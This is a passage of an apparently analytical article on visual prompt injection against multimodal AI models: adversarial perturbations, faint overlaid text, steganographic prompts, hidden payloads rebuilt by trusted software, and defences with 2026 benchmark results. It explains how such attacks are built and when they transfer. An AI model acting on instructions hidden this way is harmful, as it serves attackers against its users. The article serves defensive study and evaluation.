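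Perturbations can also influence an answer more subtly. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) optimised pictures, with changes of up to 32 steps, so that a model would answer questions correctly but with a slant, such as a cheerful reading of a share-price chart. Some pictures worked better than a typed instruction. LLaVA answered in Spanish 1% of the time when given a typed instruction to do so, and 21% of the time when given a perturbed picture.

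### Why perturbations often fail on other models

All of these attacks used the target model's weights. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main models secret, so an attacker has to optimise the picture on an open model, called a surrogate, and hope that it *transfers*, meaning that it also works on the secret model.

The patch example shows why transfer is difficult. The attacker chooses the sign of each change to match one model's weights. If another model's weights are unrelated, the changes act like random noise on it, and their effect on each number drops from 588*aε* to about 24*aε*.

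Bailey and colleagues tested the fixed-sentence attack on a model they had not optimised against, and it never worked. They then optimised one picture on two models together. The picture succeeded 99.8% of the time on one and 80.6% on the other, but 0% on a third. It made the sentence more likely on the third model, but never likely enough for the model to write it. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models and found little or no transfer except between very similar models.

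Zhang and colleagues had more success between open models. With GPT-4o, however, the pictures they altered to produce positive answers did so 23% of the time, compared with 28% for unaltered pictures. They also tested ten versions of each perturbation and kept the best, which would normally make transfer look better than it is.

### Changing what a model sees

Attacks that change what a picture seems to show transfer much better. The attacker picks a target picture *x*ₜ, such as a dog, and makes the original look like it to an open image encoder *f*:

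maximise cos(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *f*(*x*ₜ)) subject to ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε*

Encoders from different companies have learned to recognise dogs, so their weights are partly related, and a pixel change that makes one encoder respond as if the image showed a dog may do the same to another. Attackers improve their chances by optimising the change on several encoders together.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describing a perturbed image of a panda as a dog when used through their ordinary browser interfaces. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests an attack on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, using 1,000 pairs of pictures for each model. The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average.

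Such figures depend heavily on what counts as success. Researchers usually ask another AI model to score, from 0 to 1, how closely the attacked model's description matches the target. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that, at a strict threshold of 0.9, its best attack succeeded 3.3% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 12.1% against two Claude 4.6 models. Many perturbed pictures evidently move the description towards the target without producing a close match.

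Newer models do not seem consistently safer. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), small GPT-5 models resisted transferred attacks better than small GPT-4.1 models, but the attack on the GPT-5.6 models still worked more than half the time.

A model that mistakes a panda for a dog has received false information without being told to do anything. The mistake can still do harm, for instance if it leads an agent to buy the wrong product. But the attacker can only make the model see what a picture could show, and no photograph of an object means "email this file to me".

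### A faint sentence combined with a perturbation

Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, got round this by using an image of the sentence they wanted the model to produce, written in white on black, as the target. They altered an ordinary photograph so that open encoders would produce similar vectors for it and the target image. They also moved the photograph's vectors closer to those of the same sentence as typed text.

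The attack combined the perturbation with real text, which Goodside's white square also contained. Ding and colleagues first printed the sentence faintly across the middle of the photograph and let the optimisation adjust its size and angle. The letters and the perturbation together could change a colour value by at most 16 steps. The text alone was too faint to have much effect unless the user asked about text in the picture.

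The experiments covered two tasks, with 100 pictures each. In one, the user asked for a description and the attacker wanted the model to produce a sentence advising a web search. In the other, the user asked a science question and the attacker wanted the model to answer "None of the above". The experiments also included five earlier methods, adapted to the same tasks, for comparison.

| Model | Descriptions: success rate | Best earlier method | Science questions: success rate | Best earlier method |
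|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 42% | 82% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 29% | 58% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 69% | 79% | 42% |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 6% | 2% | 0% |

In a larger test with 1,000 pictures, the success rates for descriptions were 65% for GPT-4o, 54% for GPT-5 and 73% for Gemini 2.5. The attack transferred to these three commercial models but failed on the fourth. Without the faint letters, the success rate for GPT-4o's descriptions fell from 74% to 54%. It fell to 22% when the researchers kept the letters but stopped making the photograph resemble the picture of the sentence, so the perturbation contributed more to the attack's success than the letters did.

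Ding and colleagues describe success as producing the exact target sentence, but they counted any answer that another model scored above 0.3 for similarity to it. Judging by the average scores, the successful descriptions can't have averaged more than about 0.5, so many probably mentioned the sentence among other things. The science answers are stronger evidence. Their average score was almost the same as their success rate, so nearly every success was a full match.

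Even there, the hidden words were the answer, not an instruction to give it. A model that appears to read "None of the above" in a picture may treat it as the answer, just as the models in the surgical study accepted a false caption. The study also gave the models no tools to misuse.

Bailey's method could produce a fixed sentence when the size of the changes was limited, although Ding and colleagues also write that it could not. It failed only at one or two steps and reached 94% at four, but it could not transfer.

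### A perturbation that changes the question

In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to change how a model understands both the picture and the user's question. In one test, the user asked whether any cutlery was visible, and the attacker wanted the model to behave as if the user had shown it a sheep and asked what animal it was.

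Yang and colleagues looked for where the model combines the question and the picture. They trained small classifiers on the numbers inside each layer and checked how the results changed when they reworded the question or replaced it. In the middle layers, rewording made little difference but asking about something else changed the results a lot, so those layers appeared to combine the picture with the meaning of the question. They then optimised the perturbation to make three of those layers respond as they would to the sheep and the animal question, while also making the desired answer more likely. They allowed changes of 16 steps per colour value on average, with larger changes in the important parts of the picture.

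The method's success rate averaged 66% across six models and three collections of pictures. Yang and colleagues report that this was 49 percentage points higher than the average of four earlier methods. The best of those four averaged 41%, about 26 points below the new method.

The study calls its setting "black-box" because the attacker does not use the target's weights, but all six targets were open models, and the researchers attacked no closed commercial one. Its results also varied widely:

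- On the collection used for the cutlery question, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, BLIVA and one version of MiniGPT-4 gave the attacker's answer at least 90% of the time. These models are closely related, since the others reuse visual components from BLIP-2.
- Qwen2.5-VL, from a different family, did so between 13% and 29% of the time, even though the surrogate was its own predecessor.
- Another version of MiniGPT-4 did so 28% of the time with the best surrogate and about 4% with the worst.

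The average uses the best surrogate for each target, which a real attacker might not be able to identify in advance. The sample size is also unclear. The study reports 500 pictures per collection, but a rate such as 28.43% is impossible with 500 pictures and fits 102.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack still depends on specific prompts, so the attacker also has to know the user's question beforehand. Their pictures worked on other models, whereas Bailey's worked with a thousand unfamiliar requests but only on the model whose weights the attacker had.

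It is also uncertain how often the perturbation changed the model's interpretation of the question. A model that answers "sheep" when asked about cutlery may have misinterpreted the question, or it may have detected a sheep in the picture and mentioned it. The best earlier method only made the picture look more like the target, yet on one collection it did almost twice as well as the new attack against Qwen2.5-VL. The new attack did better on most other models, which suggests that altering the middle layers helps.

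### Whether the picture contains an instruction

Bailey and colleagues aimed to hide instructions in a picture, which they distinguish from changing its data, as in the panda attack. The Eiffel Tower picture can reasonably be said to contain an instruction, because LLaVA responded to it much as it did to the typed claim, even on questions about rivers. But it was made from a picture of a village in France, and in informal tests the false claim had no effect on other models, which presumably still processed it as a picture of the village with some noise.

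The fact that a perturbation depends on one reader does not settle whether the image contains an instruction. The EICAR file is a program to a processor and a line of text to an editor, and people still say that it contains a program. But a processor's manual gives the meaning of each byte, so a programmer can look up the instructions in the file and change the message by changing its letters. A perturbation has no parts that can be looked up or edited this way, so an attacker who wanted to move the tower to Madrid instead would have to repeat the optimisation.

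The Spanish answers are also hard to explain as the effect of a hidden sentence. LLaVA almost never obeyed the typed instruction, so the picture can't have worked merely as a hidden copy of it. Zhang and colleagues compare their pictures to *soft prompts*, vectors that developers optimise to steer a model and that need not match any words. On that view, the picture steers the model like an instruction but may have no equivalent sentence.

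Unlike the others, Ding's pictures contain a sentence in faint letters, which someone might be able to read by increasing the contrast enough. The perturbation strengthens the same words. This may partly explain why the pictures worked on several companies' models. Bailey's moving patches suggest something similar, since recognisable letters and objects appeared in them during the optimisation, although nobody had asked for any. A perturbation that has to work in many conditions may have to rely on shapes that most models recognise, and people can sometimes see those shapes too.

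A perturbation that works on only one model can still be an active payload, because that model acts on it. To find out what it does, an investigator needs the same version of the model the victim used, and may also need the victim's exact question, because searching the file for a message won't reveal the effect.

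## Whether a model can obey a message in the lowest bits

Unlike an adversarial perturbation, steganography stores an actual message in the picture, but in every case so far someone had to supply an extractor to recover it. *Invisible Injections* (Pathade, July 2025) claims that AI models don't need one. It reports that vision-language models acted on written prompts hidden in ordinary-looking photographs 24.3% of the time, or 31.8% with the best hiding method.

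If this is right, an attacker can hide any short instruction in any photograph, without needing the model's weights or letters that a careful person might spot. That would come closer than any earlier attack to what people have long feared, a picture that carries secret commands for a machine.

### Three ways of hiding a prompt

Pathade wrote 200 short prompts, including 40 harmless ones as a control, and hid them in three ways. The first puts the prompt in the lowest bits of the colour values. A secret key determines which values the method uses, and in busy parts of the picture it uses up to three bits of each. The second alters the pattern strengths of 8×8 blocks, as steganography for JPEG does. The third uses one neural network that adds the message as a faint layer over the photograph and another that learns to read it back. The main attack combined all three.

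| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 31.8% |
| All three methods combined | 24.3% |
| Pattern strengths | 22.7% |
| Adversarial patch, for comparison | 19.7% |
| Lowest bits, adapted to the picture | 18.9% |
| Visible text on the picture, for comparison | 8.2% |
| Lowest bits, basic version | 6.3% |

MiniGPT-4, an open model, was the most vulnerable at 36.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least vulnerable at 14.8%. The paper lists eight models but gives separate results for only seven.

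The combined attack splits the prompt into three parts, hides each part in its own copy of the photograph, and then takes a weighted average of the copies. For natural photographs, the copy with the altered lowest bits has a weight of 45%. Suppose a colour value is 142, that copy raises it to 143, and the other two leave it unchanged. The average is 0.45 × 143 + 0.55 × 142 = 142.45, which an ordinary image file stores as 142. This erases the hidden bit, so even an extractor with the right key could not recover it. The combined attack also did worse than the neural method alone, although Pathade describes its effects as "synergistic".

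### What counted as obeying

Pathade counted an attempt as a success if the model's output showed "clear evidence of processing the embedded prompt", measured by matching keywords and comparing meanings. The paper defines three levels of success, from "subtle influence detectable through careful analysis" to complete obedience, but does not report how many successes reached each level. The 24.3% could therefore consist largely of answers that only faintly resemble the prompt. The paper also does not show any hidden prompt alongside a model's answer, so readers cannot judge for themselves.

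Scoring answers by whether their words and meanings match the hidden prompt can count accidental successes. If the prompt asks for details of the people in a photograph, any ordinary description of those people will seem to obey it. Pathade does not report either of two useful controls. The first would give the models unmodified photographs and score the answers against the same prompts, to measure how often accidental matches happen. The second would put random bits in the positions that held the message, to show what the distortion does when there is no message to read.

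The only control, a set of 40 harmless prompts, had a success rate of 2.1%, and Pathade concludes that the other results come from real injections. The low rate would be reasonable evidence for this if the harmless prompts were as likely as the others to match an ordinary answer by accident, but the paper doesn't describe them or explain what counted as a success for them.

The result for visible text is also hard to believe. Words written openly on the picture worked a third as often as words people could hardly see. Nagaraja and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4-turbo, which followed instructions in bright letters far more often than instructions blended into the pixels behind them. Their test had no competing request, but that can't explain the reversal.

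The strongest evidence against the claim comes from Pathade's own tests of damaged pictures. After three rounds of compression, added noise and resizing, the lowest-bit method still succeeded 11.2% of the time, a higher rate than the basic lowest-bit method achieved with undamaged pictures. A message in the lowest bits has practically no chance of surviving that treatment. The models were probably not reading the hidden prompt if their answers still matched it after it was gone.

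The success rate fell from 31.2% for prompts of 5 to 10 tokens to 9.4% for prompts of 26 to 30 tokens. Pathade attributes this to the limited room in a picture, but 30 tokens are roughly 120 letters, or about 1,000 bits, and even the smallest test pictures, at 256×256 pixels, have 196,608 lowest bits. An extractor would therefore recover the long prompts as easily as the short ones.

### How much the pictures changed

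Engineers usually describe the difference between two versions of a picture by its peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. They square the change to each colour value, take the mean of the squares (MSE), and compare it with the largest possible value:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB). A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and each additional 10 dB means the mean squared change is ten times smaller.

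If random bits replace the lowest bit of every value, half the values change by one step, so the mean squared change is 0.5 and the PSNR is about 51 dB. If random bits replace the lowest *k* bits, the mean squared change is (4ᵏ − 1)/6. For three bits, that is 10.5, which gives a PSNR of 38 dB. Pathade's pictures averaged 38.4 dB, so they changed almost as much as if random data had overwritten the lowest three bits of every colour value.

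A short message needs far less change. Hiding 1,000 bits in the smallest test picture with basic LSB replacement changes about 500 values by one step, which gives a PSNR of 74 dB. *Boosting Digital Safeguards* (2024) reports 93 to 96 dB after hiding short texts in larger pictures. The mean squared change in Pathade's pictures is more than 3,000 times what the lowest-bit method would need for the longest prompts. Hiding data in pattern strengths or with a neural network takes larger changes, so the excess is not an error. But the models received a noticeably altered photograph, and the alteration alone might change an answer. Pathade's software also looked for answers that differed from the expected response, and distortion could cause such differences without any message.

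Noise has to be fairly strong before a model reports it. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) showed 20 models pairs of pictures, an original and a copy with added noise, and increased the noise until each model noticed a difference. GPT-4o needed noise of 30.6 dB, slightly more than the best model needed.

| Change to the picture | Mean squared change | Typical change per value | PSNR |
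|---|---|---|---|
| Random data in the lowest bit | 0.5 | 0.7 steps | 51.1 dB |
| Random data in the lowest two bits | 2.5 | 1.6 steps | 44.2 dB |
| Noise that people first notice | 4.9 | 2.2 steps | 41.2 dB |
| Pathade's pictures, on average | 9.4 | 3.1 steps | 38.4 dB |
| Random data in the lowest three bits | 10.5 | 3.2 steps | 37.9 dB |
| Noise that the best model first notices | 49 | 7.0 steps | 31.2 dB |

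Pathade's pictures fall between the human threshold and the best model's. On these figures, a person is more likely than a model to notice the change, but an invisible injection requires the opposite. The comparison is rough because the people in Chen's study looked for flicker, which may be easier than comparing two separate pictures, and because a model can respond to a change it does not report, as adversarial perturbations show.

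Pathade also tested 150 people, who told the altered pictures from the originals 54.2% of the time. Pathade reports that this does not differ significantly from guessing (*p* = 0.089), but the paper's 95% confidence interval, 51.4% to 57.0%, excludes the 50% that guessing would give and implies a *p* of about 0.003. The practical effect is small. If participants guessed whenever they saw no difference, they saw the change in about one pair in twelve. The changes were hard to see, but calling them "invisible" is an overstatement.

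### Odd and even numbers in a visual encoder

A model that received the picture at its original size would also receive its lowest bits, but its layers might not be able to use them. In the patch encoder described earlier, each number in a patch's vector is a weighted sum of colour values, so a value of 143 contributes an amount halfway between the contributions of 142 and 144. The lowest bit, however, is 0 for both 142 and 144 and 1 for 143. To read it, the later layers would need a response that switches back and forth each time the colour value rises by one, all the way from 0 to 255.

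Researchers have trained networks to extract hidden messages from images. Ordinary training doesn't reward a VLM for reading the lowest bits, because whether a colour value is odd or even is unrelated to what a photograph shows. The model would also have to collect the right bits in the right order. In Pathade's lowest-bit method, a secret key determines which bits to read and in what order, and the model never receives that key.

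A lowest-bit message that the model can't read might still change the vectors, but only slightly. With 588 colour values per patch and weights of size *a*, random data in the lowest bit typically shifts each sum by about 17*a*. Changing every value by four steps, in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, shifts the sum by 2,352*a*. When Bailey and colleagues limited the changes in their optimised pictures to one or two steps, the pictures never made LLaVA write the chosen sentence, and random one-step changes should have even less effect.

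Pathade's best results may instead come from adversarial perturbations. Pathade mentions training the neural method "against target model features", which would produce such perturbations, and the distortion in these pictures is easily large enough to include them. However, the training formula has no term for the target model, and Pathade also assumes that the attacker has no access to that model's weights. It is therefore unclear what the network learned to do.

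None of this proves the 24.3% wrong, and a model might pick up some trace of a hidden prompt in a way nobody has thought of. But the published experiment can't distinguish this from distortion or accidental matches, and no independent team appears to have replicated it.

### Asking chatbots to read hidden messages

A more direct test is to give a chatbot a picture with a known hidden message and see whether the chatbot can read the message. Sanna and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cybercrime Detection and Digital Forensics Investigations with Artificial Intelligence*, did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT-4o. They first had each chatbot write one script to hide text in a picture and another to recover it. All three chose LSB steganography.

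The researchers used the scripts to hide the sentence "This is a secret message APWG." in a plain white PNG. Every chatbot's script recovered the sentence, including from pictures another chatbot's script had made, and so did zsteg, an ordinary program for finding hidden data. The scripts also worked on pictures from a public collection. But when the researchers uploaded the pictures to the three chatbots, none could read any of the messages, even those its own script had hidden.

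A plain white picture is about the easiest case possible because it has no scene to obscure the message. The test was also easier because the chatbots had reason to look for a message, whereas the models in Pathade's experiment would have had to find one unprompted. However, the test was a small case study of 2025 models, and some newer models receive pictures at or near their original size, so the bits are more likely to reach them.

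The chatbots' own reports were unreliable. ChatGPT produced a picture that supposedly hid the words "The password is swordfish", but neither the scripts nor zsteg could extract anything from it. A model's statement that a picture contains a hidden message is therefore weak evidence, and an investigator should check it with an extractor.

Other researchers who hide text from people in this way usually give the model some help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) pair the picture with typed prompts in *Implicit Jailbreak Attacks via Cross-Modal Information Concealment on Vision-Language Models*, a paper on defeating safety filters. *Odysseus* (2025), which also aims to defeat safety filters, supplies the system with a function that extracts the data. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise assume help in *Stego Battlefield*, a benchmark of 12 hiding methods and 8 detectors. Their attacker controls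 the extraction network or key, and a hidden instruction is useful only if something can decode it before a model acts on it. They found that making a picture look normal was relatively easy and that recovering a usable payload was harder.

### Agents that can run an extractor

Sanna's chatbots could not detect the message directly but could write a program that found it. An agent that can run code may therefore be able to read it. The agent can open the picture as a file on disk, extract the lowest bits with a few lines of code and print the result. The printed text then enters the model's context like any other tool output, and if it contains an instruction, the model may follow it.

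Most of the obstacles that a visual encoder faces don't affect a script. The software that prepares a picture for the model may shrink it, but the file on disk keeps its original pixels, and a script can read them exactly. A script can also read the comment segment, the Exif data and any data after the end-of-image marker. An agent that can run code can therefore reach a payload in almost any part of an image file.

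An agent still needs a reason to examine an image's lowest bits, and a request to describe a holiday photograph doesn't give it one. An attacker could supply a reason in a text file, as in the Ghostcommit attack, where a conventions file directed coding agents to a PNG for details. A similar file could claim that a project's settings are stored in its icon and explain how to read them. But an attacker who can place such a file can also put the harmful instruction directly in it, so the picture would only help hide the harmful part from a reviewer or scanner, as it did in the StegoAd extensions.

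Investigators may be more exposed, because they look for hidden data without an attacker prompting them to. Sanna and colleagues recommend AI models as assistants in digital forensics, where the work includes checking seized pictures for steganography. If an agent runs zsteg on a suspect's pictures, the tool will print whatever the suspect hid there, which could include a sentence addressed to the agent.

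A language model also tolerates damage that would ruin a program. If 1% of the hidden bits are wrong, about 8% of the letters are wrong, since each letter takes eight bits. A model can still read a sentence with one letter in twelve garbled. Resizing the picture makes about half the bits wrong, so almost no letters survive. In many schemes, encrypting the message removes the tolerance for small errors.

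### Text that other software rebuilds

Sometimes the software around the model runs the extractor, so the model doesn't have to. Sinha and Chavan (2026) studied this in *Hiding in Plain Floats*, using lists of decimal numbers rather than pictures. They built a system that takes files describing computer-generated sounds and landscapes and converts the numbers in each file into a readable report. A language model then summarises the report or extracts details from it. The attacker can choose the numbers in the file but can't change the conversion software or the request to the model.

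One of their methods stores each letter in the last three digits of a number. The letter Y has the code 89 in ASCII, so 0.46089 looks like the strength of a sound frequency but contains a Y. A second method turns the message into a path of points in a square. The square has four quarters, numbered 0 (bottom left), 1 (bottom right), 2 (top left) and 3 (top right). The letter K is 01001011 in binary, and its pairs of bits, 01, 00, 10 and 11, are the numbers 1, 0, 2 and 3. Each step halves both coordinates of the current point and then moves the point into the quarter with the next number. From the centre, K gives these points:

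(0.75, 0.25) → (0.375, 0.125) → (0.188, 0.563) → (0.594, 0.781)

A decoder checks which quarter each point is in and recovers 1, 0, 2, 3. Sinha and Chavan also scrambled the message and the order of the points and added small random shifts to make the lists look more like ordinary data. The conversion software reversed these steps and printed the message in the report as a hex dump, a layout programmers use to inspect files, with the bytes as codes and the matching letters beside them.

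The tests covered GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 14,400 attacks in total. The payloads were false statements in the style of a report, such as a failing quality grade, rather than commands. An attack succeeded if the model repeated a marker from the payload, even while warning about it. With the payload in plain text and no defence, 92.7% of attacks succeeded. A text classifier trained on the payloads blocked every plain-text attack, but payloads hidden in points still succeeded 94.3% of the time because the classifier recognised neither the numbers nor the hex dump.

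Under a stricter criterion, the models accepted the false grade without a warning 81.6% of the time, but put the attacker's marker near the start of their answer, the goal of another payload, only 28.8% of the time. As with the false captions on surgical videos, the attacker mostly supplied bad information. The researchers confirmed that converting the points produced the same hex dump as printing the payload directly. The models were responding to the rebuilt text and did not need to understand the numbers.

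The experiment depends heavily on the conversion software, which Sinha and Chavan wrote themselves with a decoder matched to the attacker's encoding. They do not claim that commercial systems decode points this way, and a simple check for hex dumps stopped the attack completely. Their result is more useful as a warning that a payload unreadable in the file may still reach the model as text if trusted software decodes it on the way.

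Existing image-scaling attacks rely on ordinary resizing software to make hidden words legible. A photo application that decodes QR codes or watermarks and adds their contents to a prompt could also pass an attacker's instructions to a model. A QR code can hold a whole paragraph but is easy to see. An invisible watermark usually has room for little more than an identification number, so an attacker would have to put the instruction in the record the application looks up by that number.

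## Which defences remove which payloads

No single defence covers all of these payloads, because each defence acts on only one step between the file and the harm. Re-encoding decodes a picture and saves the pixels as a new file, which changes what the file contains. A safer decoder limits what a malformed file can do. Training and filters make an AI model less likely to follow a hidden instruction, and limits on an agent's tools reduce the damage if it does.

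| Payload | Re-encoding | Safer decoder | Training and filters for the model | Limits on an agent's tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in metadata or after the picture, including polyglots | Usually removes it, because only pixels reach the new file | No effect: decoders skip these bytes | No effect: another program runs the code | Help only if an agent opens the raw file |
| Message in the lowest bits | Usually destroys it, unless the new file keeps every pixel value | No effect: the pixels are valid | Little to stop, since models apparently can't read it | Help if the agent runs an extractor |
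| Script in an SVG | Removes it if the new file contains only pixels | No effect: the browser works as designed | No effect: the browser runs the script | No effect on a person's browser |
| Data that exploits a decoder | Removes it from the new file, but may set it off first | Prevents many faults and confines others | No effect: the harm comes before the model | Little effect: the attacker bypasses the model |
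| Written instructions | Leaves legible text, may blur very faint text | No effect: the text is part of the picture | Lower the success rate | Limit the harm |
| Text that appears on resizing | May blur it, or reveal it if the software also resizes | No effect: the file is valid | Work as for other text, if they check the resized picture | Limit the harm |
| Adversarial perturbation | Weakens some, but attackers can allow for it | No effect: the pixels are valid | Uncertain: there may be no words to find | Limit the harm |

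### Re-encoding and removing metadata

Bytes after the end-of-image marker never become pixels, so re-encoding drops them, and a polyglot loses its second format. Comments and Exif data survive only if the software copies them across. Many programs do copy Exif data, partly because it records the camera's orientation. A website that drops it has to rotate the pixels first, or some photographs will appear sideways. Removing metadata without re-encoding preserves picture quality, but it leaves any payload in the pixels intact, and some tools also leave the bytes after the end-of-image marker.

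Re-encoding an image as an ordinary JPEG usually destroys a message hidden in the lowest bits of its pixel values, but re-encoding it as a PNG with the same dimensions can preserve the whole message. A website operator who wants to destroy hidden data therefore has to change the pixels slightly.

An attacker who knows the encoder can also sometimes choose pixels so that the re-encoded file contains particular bytes. Web servers should therefore never run uploaded files as scripts. A website that has to keep SVGs as SVGs can serve them from a separate domain where nobody logs in, so that a script in one of them can't use a member's login.

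Compression removes some of the fine detail in an adversarial perturbation, but an attacker can include compression in the optimisation and look for changes that survive it. Legible letters survive JPEG compression without this step because they are coarse enough.

The re-encoder has to open every file that strangers upload, so it needs a safer decoder more than most programs do.

### Isolating decoders and preventing memory faults

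A *sandbox* is a process that the operating system allows to do very little. The main program sends it the compressed file and gets pixels back, so an attacker who takes over the decoder still can't read the user's documents or connect to the internet.

Apple added a sandbox called BlastDoor to iMessage in 2020. NSO's FORCEDENTRY exploit avoided it because the phone copied supposed GIFs in a different process. Apple moved that work into BlastDoor in 2021, yet NSO broke into iPhones through iMessage again in 2023 with BLASTPASS. Isolation adds steps to an attack, but a well-funded attacker may still complete them.

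Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most memory faults. The compiler rejects most code that could misuse a pointer, and the running program checks that each write to a list falls inside it. If Microsoft had written GDI+ in such a language, a comment length of 0 could still have wrapped round to four billion, but the program would have stopped with an error instead of overwriting adjacent memory.

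Chrome's developers combine the two defences in their "rule of two". Code may do any two of the following, but never all three: handle untrusted input, use a language without memory safety, or run with high privileges. A picture decoder always handles untrusted input, so it needs either a sandbox or a safer language. Chrome already decoded pictures in a sandbox, and in 2025 it replaced its PNG decoder with one written in Rust.

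Google's Android team reported in November 2025 that memory faults made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities, down from 76% in 2019. The team had found one potential memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. This comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, because researchers have had longer to search the older code. The Rust vulnerability was in an image decoder, CrabbyAVIF, in code where the programmers had switched off some of Rust's checks. The team fixed it before release, and Android's memory allocator would have stopped anyone from exploiting it.

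WhatsApp announced in January 2026 that it had replaced 160,000 lines of C++ for checking media files with 90,000 lines of Rust. The new code looks for malformed files before they reach the phone's own decoders, which WhatsApp can't repair. There are no public figures on how many picture attacks these changes have prevented. But the flaws behind LANDFALL and the 2025 attack on Apple's ImageIO both let a decoder write outside its reserved memory, and memory-safe languages such as Rust are designed to stop that. A memory-safe language would not have stopped the Windows Metafile attack, because Windows ran the code in the file by design.

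### Checking the picture before the model reads it

An application can expose an image-scaling attack by showing the user the resized picture, as Trail of Bits recommended after its demonstration. A simpler solution is to set a maximum size and reject anything larger, so that the software never shrinks a picture after the user has seen it. If the user then shrinks the picture to fit, any hidden text appears on their screen before they upload the picture.

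A preview is less useful against other hidden text. Goodside's off-white letters would still look like a blank square in the preview. An agent may also open hundreds of pictures with nobody there to check the previews.

Software can check the resized picture for instructions by running text recognition on it and passing the words to a classifier. The text recognition has to read at least as well as the model it protects, or it will miss faint letters that the model can read. A second vision-language model might read them, but the instructions could mislead it too. Text recognition can't detect a perturbation that contains no words.

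Microsoft uses a technique called *spotlighting* to isolate untrusted material, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The technique marks the material so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request, for example by putting a special character between all the words of a web page. A picture has no characters to mark. The application could first convert any text in the picture to characters, but the model would still need the pixels to answer questions about the rest of the picture.

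### What the 2026 tests found

Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, while preserving its ability to finish legitimate tasks. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

An outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan produced higher attack rates. Gray Swan runs competitions in which people attack AI agents, and selects attacks that work on several models. The agents write code, use tools or operate a computer through its graphical interface, and the attacks try to make them leak data, destroy files or move money. The table combines OpenAI's results with those in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

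| Model | Chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The comparison is approximate because the companies used slightly different sets of about 1,800 attacks, and the safeguards around the models differed. The results date from early September 2026, and both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) cover these newer models.

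These tests only partly involved pictures. An agent that operates a graphical interface works from screenshots, and Anthropic also ran browser tests with attacks placed in screenshots or page text. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Fable 5.1's rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% for graphical computer use, 0.3% for coding and zero for other tools. Neither company gives separate injection results for faint letters, image scaling or perturbations. OpenAI's image tests instead measure whether the model responds safely when a user combines a picture with a forbidden request.

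Agents that use a graphical interface have quickly become harder to attack. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in such an interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others. In September, only 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's computer-use test, although the attackers in the two tests may have differed.

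Results on a fixed set of attacks can also look better than they should. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts against Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. By September, the rate was 4.8%. In the meantime, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and changed the safeguards in the test, so the model itself had not necessarily become worse.

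Anthropic therefore also tests against an attacker that learns. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each one. The newest version of the attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. All the successes came after a safety classifier had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed none of the injections. Users get answers from both models, so the 57% rate is the better guide to what this attacker could do to the system.

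### Whether filters can ever be enough

A filter can't simply block every instruction in a picture, because users often want a model to follow one. For example, a user might photograph a broken thermostat with a label that reads "hold the reset button for ten seconds". An agent asked to reset the thermostat through its app should follow the label, but an agent asked only for the model number should not. The picture is the same either way, so a filter that examines only the picture can't determine whether to block the instruction.

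A filter that also sees the user's request can do better, but it still has to judge what the user would want. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, argue that filtering will remain fragile while trusted instructions and untrusted content enter a model as one sequence of tokens. In their tests of coding assistants, planted text made the assistants carry out harmful actions in 41% to 84% of cases. They did not test pictures, but their argument also applies to pictures because a picture's vectors enter the same sequence. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

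Companies that use layered defences reply that no single layer has to be perfect. Anthropic's auto mode uses one set of classifiers to inspect what tools return to the model and another to check the actions the model requests. If each layer independently let through 10% of attacks, only 1% would pass both. In the browser test, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without these safeguards, and none succeeded with auto mode on.

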